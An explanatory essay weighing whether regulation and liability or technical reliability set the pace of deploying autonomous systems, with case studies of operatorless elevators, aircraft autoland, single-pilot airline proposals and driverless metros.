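# Certification, Liability and the Delay Between Capability and Deployment of Autonomous Systems

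## The claim that rules, not technology, set the pace

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include airliners that land themselves in fog, driverless trains, surgical robots and self-driving cars. AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that take a sequence of actions towards a goal with little human direction, are also autonomous systems. Where a failure can kill or ruin someone, governments and courts usually want some control. Governments may require certification, which means a regulator must find that the system meets a stated safety standard before it is used. Courts impose liability, the legal duty to pay for harm the system causes.

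Forecasters disagree about how much certification and liability delay the deployment of autonomous systems. The strong claim is that they are the binding constraint in high-stakes work, meaning that working machines are waiting on them and that removing this obstacle alone would bring deployment forward. The weak claim, which is much easier to defend, is that approval and liability add a delay that forecasts based on technical progress leave out, whatever else holds a machine back.

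Several people have bluntly made the strong form of this claim. Bradley Tusk, who had handled politics for Uber and then ran a firm that helps startups with regulation, told Fortune (2016) that driverless cars would never work if companies had to win permission town by town. *People, not new technologies, are the next hurdle in robotaxi adoption* (Austin, 2025) cites Kerry Xu, who manages the Chinese robotaxi firm WeRide in Singapore, as saying that the technology is mature enough to scale and that regulation and public acceptance are the remaining hurdles. In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, head of New York City's public hospitals, said the hospitals could replace many of their radiologists at once if they were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. All three had a stake in the claim, since Tusk sold help with regulation, Xu sells robotaxis and Katz pays radiologists.

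According to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026), robotaxis were running in many American cities by July 2026, although Congress had still passed no law on them and states and cities kept writing their own. The patchwork of laws that Tusk feared did not prevent deployment, though it may still have delayed it.

### Five dates in the life of a machine

Much of the disagreement over whether rules or technology set the pace arises because people measure the delay between different events. The elevator without an operator is a simple case for distinguishing those events.

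*Demonstration* is the first time a system performs the task in the real world. John H. Clark, a Boston engineer, applied in August 1886 for a patent on a lift controlled by two electric push buttons, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. According to a later instalment, the first operatorless lifts appeared in private houses, from the 1890s, and then in small apartment buildings.

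A system reaches *adequate reliability* when it fails rarely enough for its role, whether or not anyone has yet permitted its use. Nobody recorded when lifts reached that point, and the date must differ between a house, where one car serves a family, and an office tower, where several cars have to share many passengers.

*Permission* is the legal right to use the system in ordinary service, and a system has it if no law prohibits that use. According to ASME's *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights*, the first city lift codes appeared in San Francisco, Boston and New York between 1911 and 1914, and insurers helped to draft them. The earliest push-button lifts came before these codes, so their owners had no city code to satisfy.

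*Unattended operation* begins when a machine runs with no one present who is responsible for taking over. In private houses, this began almost at once. In new office buildings, it began in 1950, first at the Atlantic Refining Company in Dallas and a few months later in New Orleans, where four Otis elevators ran in a coordinated pattern, one leaving the top floor as another left the ground. The architecture blog Southeastern Architecture (2011) describes both office installations.

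*Routine use* comes when buyers and passengers treat the unattended machine as ordinary. Charles Lerch, a lift engineer, wrote in a 1953 patent application that automatic lifts were quickly gaining popularity, in a passage reprinted in Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*. Yet manufacturers were still fitting recorded voices to calm passengers. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* includes the view of a *New Yorker* writer at the time, who thought the lifts were already more skilful than human operators and the voice was a temporary measure to win acceptance for them.

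The automatic elevator took half a century or more to get from a house in the 1890s to a Dallas office in 1950. The deployment lag alone, from demonstration to permission, was roughly zero for the house lift. City codes cannot explain the delay before 1911. In later decades, the need to control several cars as a group may explain it, as may a slow building trade. New Orleans, for example, had put up few commercial offices in the twenty years before 1950.

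The strong claim requires permission to come last, and by a wide margin. Suppose a machine becomes reliable enough ten years after demonstration, a regulator would permit it in year twelve, and it starts to pay for itself in year fifteen. If these obstacles run in parallel, deployment waits for the last one, so abolishing the approval rule gains nothing. If the machine would pay for itself from year eight, abolishing the rule gains two years. Those two years are the approval lag, the part of the deployment lag that falls after the machine becomes reliable enough. The weak claim requires only that some of the approval work cannot start until the maker has a finished machine, so the time it takes adds to the time already spent.

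Rules can also slow the technology itself. A developer who expects regulators to refuse approval may never spend the money needed to make a machine reliable, and the delay will later appear to have been purely technical. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues more generally that laws written for one technology lock in early designs, discourage experiment and protect established firms. However, he relies heavily on the history of the printing press, novels and comic books, which don't pose the physical dangers that autonomous machines can. The same effect is plausible for autonomous machines, but his cases are weak evidence of how large it is.

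### How rules hold a machine back

Rules most visibly delay deployment by requiring approval before use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides software that reads medical images into assistive and autonomous tools, as Deena Mousa explains in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. An assistive tool, whose output a licensed physician must check and sign, has to match products already on sale. The maker of an autonomous tool must also prove that the software will reject any scan outside its competence, such as a blurry image or one from an unusual scanner. Retraining the model means seeking approval again, so the version on sale trails the best one in the laboratory. Other approval rules limit how many units a company can deploy. As of October 2024, US regulators let a carmaker deploy only 2,500 vehicles a year under an exemption from the safety standards. Claims Journal's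 *Musk’s Vow to Make Lots of Robotaxis Conflicts With US Rules* (2024) compared that limit with Tesla's sales of nearly half a million cars in one quarter.

Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the standard, and the regulator can act afterwards. This removes the wait for approval, but the maker bears the risk that the declaration is wrong.

Courts award damages only after harm occurs, but liability can delay deployment earlier because hospitals and makers fear being sued. When a doctor signs a report, the doctor is the obvious person to sue. If an autonomous system replaces the doctor, the hospital and the maker have to work out who would pay. Legal scholars disagree about whether the threat of liability can replace regulation. Dickinson would rely mostly on the ordinary law of negligence and fraud, applied case by case. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing about developers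 of the most advanced AI models, considers liability after the event inadequate by itself and in some respects perverse, and wants government or neutral experts to carry out examinations first. Prior approval delays every maker, careful or careless, while liability mainly delays those with enough money to lose.

Insurers can keep a system out of use even after regulators have approved it. Mousa reports that malpractice policies in American radiology now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and that one insurer, Berkley, sells an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers fear that one faulty program can injure many patients at once, whereas a bad doctor injures them one at a time. A developer can get around this by accepting some of the liability itself. Digital Diagnostics, whose eye-disease screener IDx-DR has FDA clearance to work without a physician reading the image,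 promises to reimburse clinics for damages caused by the software's errors. To qualify, clinics must follow the label, which requires adult patients, good photographs and no earlier diagnosis.

The last route is a law that reserves the work for a licensed human. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, list American rules against the unauthorised practice of law as one of three bottlenecks between capable AI and cheaper legal help. A maker can meet a certification standard by building a safer machine, but a program cannot become a member of the bar, however reliable it is, unless the law changes. The strong claim is therefore most convincing where licensing rules apply.

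### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow diffusion

The best-known general argument that deployment lags capability is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish four stages: inventing a method, building products on it, a person or firm adopting a product, and the product's diffusion through society. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades.

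The main reason they give for slow deployment in safety-critical work is that testers cannot foresee how a complex model will fail. They compiled about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most used simple regression techniques that were decades old. Their main example of failure is a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool had been learning partly from the doctor's own suspicion of sepsis.

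Their other reason is that safety concerns can slow learning. The game program AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and updating software, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between doing a task and doing it reliably the capability–reliability gap.

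In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor argue that regulators such as the FDA, and laws such as the EU's AI Act, often enforce limits on how fast AI is deployed, but that those limits exist because the machines are hard to trust. People who cite the essay to show that rules set the pace tend to miss this. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, repealing the rules would leave most of the delay in place or lead to accidents. They write that regulation played a small but helpful part in the development of self-driving cars, through light rules and the standing threat of a revoked licence. They also say that they are recommending as well as predicting, so they want some of the delay they describe.

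The survey of fifty uses shows that old methods persist, but safety is only one possible explanation. A simple model may also predict human behaviour nearly as well as a complicated one and cost less to run. The essay calls for more empirical work on the lag and its causes. A later piece in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, describes a case outside the regulated fields. Almost a year after OpenAI put slower "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than one user in a hundred chose them on a given day, though no certificate or licence was needed. In a May essay, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) again list regulation as one of several limits, alongside product-building and changes to workflow.

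If the claim that rules set the pace is wrong, the most likely reason is competition. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a balanced summary, raises the possibility that startups, lightly regulated countries or firms that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi law, will adopt early and outcompete the cautious. Rules would then set the pace only in the places that kept them.

### The rival explanations

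The simplest rival explanation is that the technology was not yet good enough. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*, which reported Katz's remark, also included a reply from Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist, who said that readings by AI alone would immediately cause injury and death. Suhail has a stake too, but some figures support him. Mousa reports that a tool's performance can drop by as much as twenty percentage points on scans from a hospital that did not supply its training data, and that of the 2024 models whose makers disclosed the number of test sites, 38 percent had data from a single hospital.

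Her account of an older generation of software is even stronger evidence against the strong claim. The FDA approved computer-aided reading of mammograms in 1998. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began paying extra for it in 2001, and by 2010 radiologists used it on about 74 percent of American mammograms. Yet the software had done poorly from the start. In a study of 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 clinics from 1998 to 2002, doctors at the seven clinics that had adopted the software performed 20 percent more biopsies and found no more cancer. Regulators had allowed the software before it was reliable enough, even with a doctor supervising it.

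Average accuracy can hide rare failures. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assured Autonomy* that such failures cause most of the harm in high-stakes operations, and that generative models are hard to certify against them because they are trained to produce plausible output. Their argument concerns design and does not rest on measured failure rates. Engineers commonly respond to this difficulty by narrowing the task. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), most deployed autonomous systems are reliable only under carefully defined conditions, often with good reason, and a demonstration under those conditions does not show that the system would be reliable outside them.

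Money is another rival explanation for the delay. A machine that reads scans saves little if reading scans is a small part of a radiologist's job, and in a study of three hospitals in 2012, radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time reading them. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* attributes the slow uptake of radiology AI to poor incentives, muddled workflows and unhelpful payment models, as well as worries about liability. Euronews (2026) lists expensive hardware, strict approval timetables and compulsory safety monitors among the obstacles to Volkswagen's robotaxis in Europe.

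Resistance from the public and from workers can also delay deployment. Gizmodo, comparing lifts with driverless cars, notes that passengers feared lifts without operators. In April 2026 the physicians' union Doctors Council publicly opposed Katz's idea (Doctors Council, 2026). Resistance is hard to separate from regulation because it so often becomes regulation. Axios found unions defeating legislation on self-driving cars in many American states. In such cases the delay can't be blamed on the law alone, because the drivers' union caused it, or on the union alone, because it needed a legislature.

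### Evidence that could tell them apart

Firms' actions are better evidence than statements from interested parties, which are plentiful but weak. Electrek reported that while Tesla was promising robotaxis in new states, it had not yet filed the paperwork in places such as Arizona and Nevada. Regulators cannot be delaying an application that a firm has not filed, although the firm may be holding back because it expects a refusal. The exemption cap of 2,500 vehicles allows a similar check, since it constrains only a maker that is ready to build more than that.

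Timing also helps show whether a rule was the binding constraint. If it was, use should rise soon after the rule is removed. If use barely changes for years, the obstacle was cost, habit or the machine itself. Use of the mammography software rose after approval and after Medicare began to pay for it, but the software still did not find more cancers. A rise in use after approval therefore shows that the rule or the price was holding buyers back, but not that the machine was ready.

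The most informative comparison is of the same machine under two legal systems. Medical Brief describes a chest X-ray reader from the company Oxipit that had clearance to work without a physician in the European Union when the US market had no such product. If European hospitals adopt it widely, that would suggest American rules are delaying deployment. If they rarely use it, the rules were probably not the main obstacle. The comparison also has to allow for differences in radiologists' pay and in how hospitals earn their money.

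Failure rates at the time a system was permitted to operate unsupervised would be stronger evidence than any of this, because they would show directly when the system became reliable enough. They are also the hardest evidence to get, since serious failures are rare by the time anyone considers removing the human supervisor, and that supervisor prevents some of the accidents researchers would need to count.

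## Automatic landing of aircraft, 1945 to 2026

An automatic landing system, or autoland, flies an aircraft down to the runway and lands it while the pilots supervise. British engineers demonstrated one in July 1950. In December 1968, the French-built Caravelle became the first airliner certified to land in thick fog. Engineers spent most of the 18 years in between working on the system itself and the radio signals it needed, so the gap is not good evidence that rules set the pace.

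### How an aircraft lands itself

An aircraft landing in cloud follows two radio beams from the airport, which together form the instrument landing system (ILS). The localizer marks the line of the runway, and the glideslope marks the angle of descent, normally about three degrees. Each transmitter sends two overlapping signals, one carrying a 90-hertz tone and the other a 150-hertz tone. The tones are equally strong along the correct path, so the autopilot steers to keep them balanced.

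Accuracy matters more as the aircraft gets lower. A small change of course takes about ten seconds, in which an aircraft flying at 180 knots covers 3,000 feet. At a height of 300 feet it is still about 6,000 feet from touchdown and can make the correction, but at 100 feet it has only 2,000 feet left, which is too short.

The early glideslope was unreliable below about 200 feet, so the first British airliner systems ignored it from that height and held the rate of descent of the previous few seconds. A radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground, triggers the flare at about 50 feet. The nose comes up and the engines throttle back so that the aircraft settles gently. If the aircraft is pointing into a crosswind, the system also has to straighten it before the wheels touch. After touchdown, the localizer keeps it on the centreline.

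A fault during the flare can push a control surface all the way over before the crew can react. The designers of the Trident, a British three-engined jet, dealt with this by building three control channels with no parts in common. Switches compared the outputs and disconnected a channel if its output differed from the other two.

If each of the three channels failed during the critical seconds once in 10,000 landings, for example, two would fail together about once in 33 million landings, provided that the failures were independent. Shared parts would break that assumption, because one broken part could disable every channel at once.

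Landing approvals are divided into categories according to how little the pilots can see. An ordinary ILS approach, Category I, has a decision height of 200 feet, where the pilot must either see enough to land or climb away. The limits for the other categories have changed slightly over the years, but Category II roughly allows a decision height of 100 feet and visibility along the runway of 300 to 400 metres. Category IIIA allows a lower decision height, or none, with visibility of about 200 metres. Category IIIB allows visibility down to about 50 metres, so the system also has to steer the aircraft along the runway after touchdown. Each category applies to the aircraft, the airport and the crew together, so a certified aircraft cannot use its approval at an airport without the right transmitters.

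### From the first demonstration to the bombers

Early in 1945 a Boeing 247 at Defford, a British military airfield, landed automatically in complete darkness. It flew onto the ground without flaring, slowly and at a shallow angle. The British government then set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit, which installed a complete system in a small de Havilland Devon and demonstrated it on 3 July 1950.

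July 1950 is the most sensible demonstration date, though others are reasonable. Counting from 1945 would add five years to every lag. Counting from November 1954, when the much larger Varsity first made a fully automatic approach and landing, would subtract four years.

The 1950 system was far from ready for airline service. It had a single channel, so one failure could disable it. It also relied on two mile-long cables along the sides of the runway, because ILS was too inaccurate near the ground. Most airports had no room for the cables.

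The unit then worked mostly on other things, including landing fighters quickly and improving runway lighting. Autoland became a priority again only in 1954, when the military asked for it on the V-bombers, which carried Britain's nuclear weapons. In April 1956 the unit lost the use of the only airfield with suitable cables. That September a Canberra jet returning from trials crashed after an engine failure, killing the pilot and the scientist in charge of the project. Work resumed at Bedford in 1957, and by October 1958 the unit had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings, mostly in Canberras and Varsities.

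The Vulcan bomber made its first automatic landings between December 1959 and April 1960, and the military accepted the system for service in 1961. The deployment lag from the July 1950 demonstration to military acceptance was about 11 years. No civil regulator was involved, and autoland was a low priority for about four of those years.

### One accident in ten million landings

Airlines wanted automatic landing because fog could close Heathrow for days at a time, and because British European Airways (BEA), whose main base was there, had suffered several accidents while landing in poor visibility. In 1959 BEA and the long-haul airline BOAC placed contracts to develop autoland for the Trident and the VC10.

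Meanwhile, the landing unit, the manufacturers, the two airlines and the Air Registration Board, which set British airworthiness requirements, worked out how often such a system could be allowed to fail. The standard was that it should cause no more than one accident in ten million landings. In 1961 the Board issued a working paper on automatic flare and landing. The international visibility categories adopted in 1965 grew out of that paper.

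The target was therefore written midway through development, after the Devon flew in 1950 and about three years before the Trident made its first fully automatic landing, at Bedford in March 1964. Airlines and engineers helped to define it, so it is hard to describe it as an obstacle that outsiders imposed on a finished machine.

Engineers used calculation to check whether a system met the target, because 2,000 landings were far too few to measure an accident rate of one in ten million. They drew fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident, and multiplied the probabilities of the separate failures. A system with one channel could not plausibly have passed. The method suits equipment whose parts fail independently and at known rates.

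### Fog landings with passengers

BEA brought the system into service in stages. In June 1965, on a Trident flight from Paris to Heathrow, the autopilot carried out the flare with passengers on board. In these landings, the pilots could already see the runway. One of them steered by hand while the autopilot controlled the pitch, and a crew member could disconnect the autopilot at the first sign of trouble. Engineers next added automatic control of the throttles. As the localizer signals improved, crews left the automatic steering on for longer, and eventually until the aircraft was on the ground.

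Accounts disagree about the date of the first airline landing in very dense fog. Captain Eric Poole of BEA landed at Heathrow in visibility of about 40 metres, in November 1964 according to one account and in 1966 according to another. The later date fits the rest of the record much better, because BEA did not let the autopilot perform even the flare with passengers aboard until June 1965. The Trident was not certified for such conditions in either year, so the flight counts as a demonstration.

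The certificates came later, and one at a time.

| Date | Step | Years since July 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Military accepts autoland on the Vulcan | 11 |
| June 1965 | Automatic flare with passengers on the Trident | 15 |
| February 1968 | Trident certified for Category II | 18 |
| December 1968 | Caravelle certified for Category III | 18 |
| May 1972 | Trident certified for Category IIIA | 22 |
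| 1975 | Trident certified for Category IIIB | 25 |

The deployment lag after the July 1950 demonstration was 18 years counting to the first Category III certificate for any airliner, or 25 years counting to the Trident's Category IIIB certificate, which covered the thickest fog.

### What the years were spent on

Engineers spent much of the time developing backup channels. The system had only one channel until 1961, and the Trident's three-channel version at first disconnected itself when nothing was wrong. Engineers fixed this by allowing a little slack in the switches that compared the channels.

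Airports also had to improve. In 1958 the landing unit made automatic landings using only the ILS localizer to stay on the centreline, but this required a good site. New transmitter aerials made the cables unnecessary in the early 1960s, and abolishing certification would not have made the aerials available any sooner.

Certification may still have added some delay. The Trident qualified for Category II in February 1968 and for Category IIIA more than four years later. The dates alone don't show how much of that gap was approval lag, because they don't show when the system became reliable enough. The approval lag to Category IIIA was at most eight years, and would have been that long only if the Trident had been reliable enough at its first automatic landing in March 1964. The false disconnections make that unlikely.

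Comparing military and civil dates is the closest this history comes to testing the same technology under two sets of rules. The military accepted the Vulcan's system seven years before the Caravelle received its Category III certificate and 11 years before the Trident reached Category IIIA. But the Vulcan carried no passengers, and its single-channel system could not have met the standard that the airlines were helping to write. The gap reflects the extra time needed to make the system safe enough for airliners, and perhaps some time spent on paperwork.

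Military programs did not have to meet civil rules, but they were not always faster. American tests of automatic landing on the C-141, a transport aircraft, ran from 1969 to 1972 and missed their objectives because the system performed poorly. By then the Caravelle airliner already had its Category III certificate.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was sceptical at first, preferring better instruments for a human pilot over full automation. In 1961 it sent a DC-7 to Bedford to have the British system fitted and tested. After further tests in the United States, the evidence persuaded the FAA to become a strong supporter, ending a fairly short delay.

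A clearer case of regulators holding back a workable system came decades later. A head-up display projects guidance into the pilot's view of the runway, and in 1989 Alaska Airlines used one to land a passenger jet by hand in Category III fog. Some airlines then wanted a cheaper hybrid, in which pilots would use the display to monitor a less reliable autoland system. European authorities were very reluctant to certify it because it departed from the fully automatic systems they trusted. They accepted it after British Airways pilots, working with Alaska Airlines and Boeing, showed it was feasible.

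### Certified, but not always wanted

Trident crews had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service by 1980. The VC10 also had the technology but made only 3,500 before 1974, when its use was cut for economic reasons. In North America, very low visibility often came with gusts or blowing snow, which either ruled out the early systems or prevented flying anyway. Few airlines there would pay for the equipment.

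When British Airways replaced its Tridents with the Boeing 757, the new aircraft initially had poorer low-visibility capability than the old ones being scrapped. A senior Boeing executive could not see why the airline cared, since only two or three runways in North America allowed full use of Category III. British Airways had 12 on its domestic routes. In this case permission was available and the technology worked, so deployment was limited by what buyers would pay.

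Fog still reduces an airport's traffic even when the aircraft can land automatically. Aircraft on the ground can disturb the localizer beam, so controllers have to leave larger gaps between arrivals. In December 2006 fog cut landings at Heathrow from about 60 an hour to 30, although most of the airlines using it had autoland.

### Why two pilots remain

The autoland certificates covered one function, in stated conditions, with a trained crew monitoring it. On the Boeing 747-400, for example, the crosswind limit for an automatic landing is 25 knots, or five knots with an engine out. If the system loses a channel before decision height, the crew must decide whether to continue under a less demanding category or climb away. Autoland has operated under supervision for about six decades, and airliners still need two pilots.

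Aircraft makers would now like to reduce that number for part of the flight, so that long flights can carry fewer pilots. They asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) about "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. EASA commissioned a study, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, of whether this could be as safe as flying with two pilots throughout. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) sets out the results. The study covered scenarios from a wrong airspeed to a fire, using published research, industry interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments.

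*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the larger experiment, in which nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024. Each crew flew two scenarios, normally with the first officer alone at the controls and the captain out of the cockpit. In the first, a passenger fell ill while the weather worsened at Lisbon, the obvious place to divert. In the second, two hydraulic systems failed, one after the other.

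In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain, and in four of those eight the crew later changed the choice. One pilot picked Lisbon without noticing that the airport had restricted its runway and then closed. Pilots rated their mental workload during the hydraulic failure anywhere from close to zero to the maximum of ten. Several said the same failure would have been far harder in an older, less automated aircraft.

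The procedure also required a returning captain to sit for 15 minutes without acting, to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. Five of the nine captains broke this rule in the medical scenario and six in the hydraulic one. They had not been asleep, because the researchers had sent them to a briefing room or a coffee bar, so the test was better evidence of whether captains will wait than of how well a newly woken captain would fly. With nine crews and no comparison runs with two pilots in the cockpit throughout, the experiment could expose weaknesses but not measure how common they are.

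The smaller experiment, reported in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia"* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), did include real sleep. The researchers planned for ten crews but recruited five. Pilots arrived at three in the morning, and one of each pair slept in an A320 simulator with electrodes on his face. For three crews, an airport closure cut the rest short, and an engine fire followed three minutes later. The other two crews had the same fire well after the rest period had ended. The two groups did not differ in how quickly they dealt with the fire, but one of the three suddenly woken pilots judged himself unfit to act and left his captain to finish the checklist alone. With so few crews, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of sleep inertia.

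Rutten, Zon and Roelen concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated" when one pilot flies alone during cruise. Their main concerns were cross-checking, sleep inertia (which can last up to 35 minutes) and detecting a pilot who has fallen ill. A colleague notices incapacitation in about 90 seconds on average, and the sensors they reviewed were less accurate. Manufacturers had not given them details of the new cockpit systems meant to help. Their conclusion leaves open the possibility that flying alone in cruise is safe. They also expected no clear financial gain unless regulators changed the limits on pilots' working hours, so the two-pilot rule may not be the only obstacle.

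Flying with one pilot from take-off to landing is harder still. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) concluded that the aircraft would need to be able to fly itself, because there is almost no time to react if the pilot collapses near the ground. It cites American accident records from 1980 to 1989, in which 32 cases of pilot incapacitation in charter and similar operations led to 32 deaths, all in aircraft with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely each time.

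Pilots' organisations welcomed the results. IFALPA's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* presents the study as confirmation of pilots' concerns, and ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* announces that the transport workers' federation has joined the campaign. Both bodies represent people whose jobs are at stake. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) raise similar medical objections, including that a pilot flying alone may urgently need the toilet and would have to wake the other to take over.

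EASA has said that it will first evaluate new cockpit technology in ordinary two-pilot flying and consider smaller crews only if the data show a safety benefit. BEA did much the same in 1965, when its pilots watched the autopilot flare in clear conditions before trusting it in fog. EASA is also preparing specific requirements for AI in the cockpit, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

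Regulators can also withdraw permission to fly with fewer pilots. In September 2026 the FAA ended an exemption that had let one pilot fly certain older Cessna Citation jets, citing safety concerns and widespread noncompliance with the old rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). The exemption was 40 years old and covered about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). Two industry groups questioned the decision and asked to see the data behind it (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*).

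### Garmin's emergency system

An emergency autoland system from the electronics company Garmin can land a small aircraft when nobody aboard is fit to fly it. A passenger can press a button to engage it, or it can engage automatically if the pilot stops responding. It selects an airport based on wind, weather and fuel, broadcasts its planned actions by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. Garmin began studying the idea in 2001, launched the programme in 2010 and started flight tests in 2014. The FAA certified the system in May 2020, about six years later.

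Garmin had made roughly 800 test landings by then, less than half the number the British unit had made by 1958. An airliner's system needs more testing because it has to be safe on every foggy landing, while Garmin's is for flights that would probably end in a crash without it. Even a fairly unreliable system would save lives on those flights, as long as it rarely took control from a healthy pilot.

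By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft carried Garmin Autoland, and it had been used in one recorded emergency (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). On 20 December 2025 a King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing out of Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged automatically and flew the aircraft to an airport near Denver, announcing "pilot incapacitation" on the way (AIN, *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*).

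Both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin pressure had failed. They chose to leave the system on and watched it, ready to take over. The only emergency landing on record was therefore supervised in practice, and more than six years after certification the system had not yet landed an aircraft whose pilot could not fly.

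## Driverless trains, 1928 to 2026

Two pilots still supervise an airliner's automatic landing, but many trains run with no staff aboard. Engineers in Berlin tested a train without a driver in 1928, and the first unattended passenger lines opened in the early 1980s. By the end of 2023, about 115 metro lines ran unattended, roughly one in seven worldwide. Cities had built nearly all of them that way from the start. Converting an old line is harder and more expensive, which explains more of the delay than safety regulation does.

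### The four grades of automation

The rail industry sorts trains into four grades of automation (GoA), defined in the international standard IEC 62267. The version below follows the *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020) from UITP, the international association of public transport operators and authorities.

| Grade | Who starts and stops the train | Who closes the doors | Who deals with a disruption |
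|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA2 | Machine | Driver | Driver |
| GoA3 | Machine | Attendant | Attendant |
| GoA4 | Machine | Machine | Machine, with staff in a control centre |

Even at GoA1 a protection system can brake the train if the driver makes a dangerous mistake. GoA2 is supervised operation. Only GoA4 is unattended, because a GoA3 train carries someone who is responsible in an emergency, though newspapers call both "driverless".

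Automated driving is much easier on a closed track than on a road. A train can't steer, so the computer only has to control its speed and where it stops. The signalling system already tracks the other trains, so the computer doesn't have to detect them itself. On most unattended lines the trains report their positions by radio, and the control system calculates how far each one may safely go. If something fails, the train can usually stop, and the signals hold back the train behind it. A car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit, and its computer also has to recognise cyclists, roadworks and police officers.

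Protecting the track on driverless lines requires construction and equipment. In 2018, according to UITP, 77 percent of stations on unattended lines had platform screen doors, which keep passengers off the track. Most of the others relied on sensors that detect intruders.

Stopping is not always safe, however. If a train fills with smoke in a tunnel, someone has to get the passengers out. The driver does this on a conventional line, and it has proved the hardest part of the job to automate.

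### From Berlin to Lille

A 1928 test near Krumme Lanke station, on Berlin's underground railway, showed that a train could move without a driver, but this was far from a driverless passenger service.

Passengers first rode an automatically driven train in Paris on 13 April 1952. The rubber-tyred prototype ran on a 770-metre shuttle line, following a guide cable between the tracks, until May 1956. Staff often invited passengers to press the start button. The operator lacked the money to extend automatic driving to the rest of the network until 1966, when it began with Line 11. By 1979, according to RATP Group's *Helping you navigate the city easily with automated metros*, 90 percent of the Paris metro had automatic driving with staff on board.

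London began passenger trials of automatic driving in 1964, on the Hainault to Woodford section of the Central line, and opened the Victoria line with automatic driving on 1 September 1968. Coils on the front of each Victoria line train picked up signals from the running rails. One rail carried safety information continuously, and if the train lost this signal, a valve tripped and applied the brakes. The other rail carried commands to start, change speed or stop. The driver, now called a train operator, closed the doors and pressed two buttons together to start the train.

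Kobe in Japan opened the Port Island Line in 1981, and Lille in northern France followed in 1983. Some classifications put the Kobe line slightly below GoA4, which would make Lille's the first fully unattended metro. Both cities built new lines, with trains, stations and signalling designed together. The Kobe line opened 29 years after an automated train first carried passengers in Paris and 53 years after the Berlin test, although a depression and a world war took up much of the longer gap.

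Cost is the only clear reason for delay in these early decades, and the evidence for it comes from Paris. The dates alone do not rule out regulatory caution elsewhere. But France had already permitted unattended trains when Lille's metro opened, and Paris still kept drivers on its existing lines for another generation.

### Converting an old line

Line 1, the oldest and busiest line in Paris, began running trains automatically with a driver aboard in 1972. It became fully unattended in 2012, 29 years after Lille's metro. Paris had already opened an unattended line, Line 14, in 1998, so French law was not what kept drivers on Line 1 for the next 14 years.

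The line was hard to convert because workers had to fit platform doors and new signalling, and bring in new trains, while passengers kept using the old ones. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 RATP Dev study based on more than 30 interviews across the industry, describes why such work is slow. Many metros run for about 20 hours a day, and maintenance crews need the remaining hours. Engineers can do only part of the testing elsewhere, and the old and new systems have to work side by side for a while. RATP Dev operates automated metros, so its enthusiasm for them deserves some scepticism, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

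The operator expected Line 1 to repay the investment within 15 years, according to a presentation published by the Florence School of Regulation (2016). That is a reasonable return for a railway, but it gives a city little reason to scrap signalling that would work for years more. Operators tend to convert lines when the old equipment needs replacing anyway. UITP noted in its 2018 report that the more than 140 metro lines opened in the 1970s and 1980s were reaching that point.

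The later conversion of Line 4 cost €480 million for 14 kilometres, and the line became unattended in 2023. Railway Gazette reported that Jean Castex, the operator's chief executive, said the project was more challenging than Line 1. The regional transport authority decided in 2022 to automate Line 13, and Siemens has since won the control system contract.

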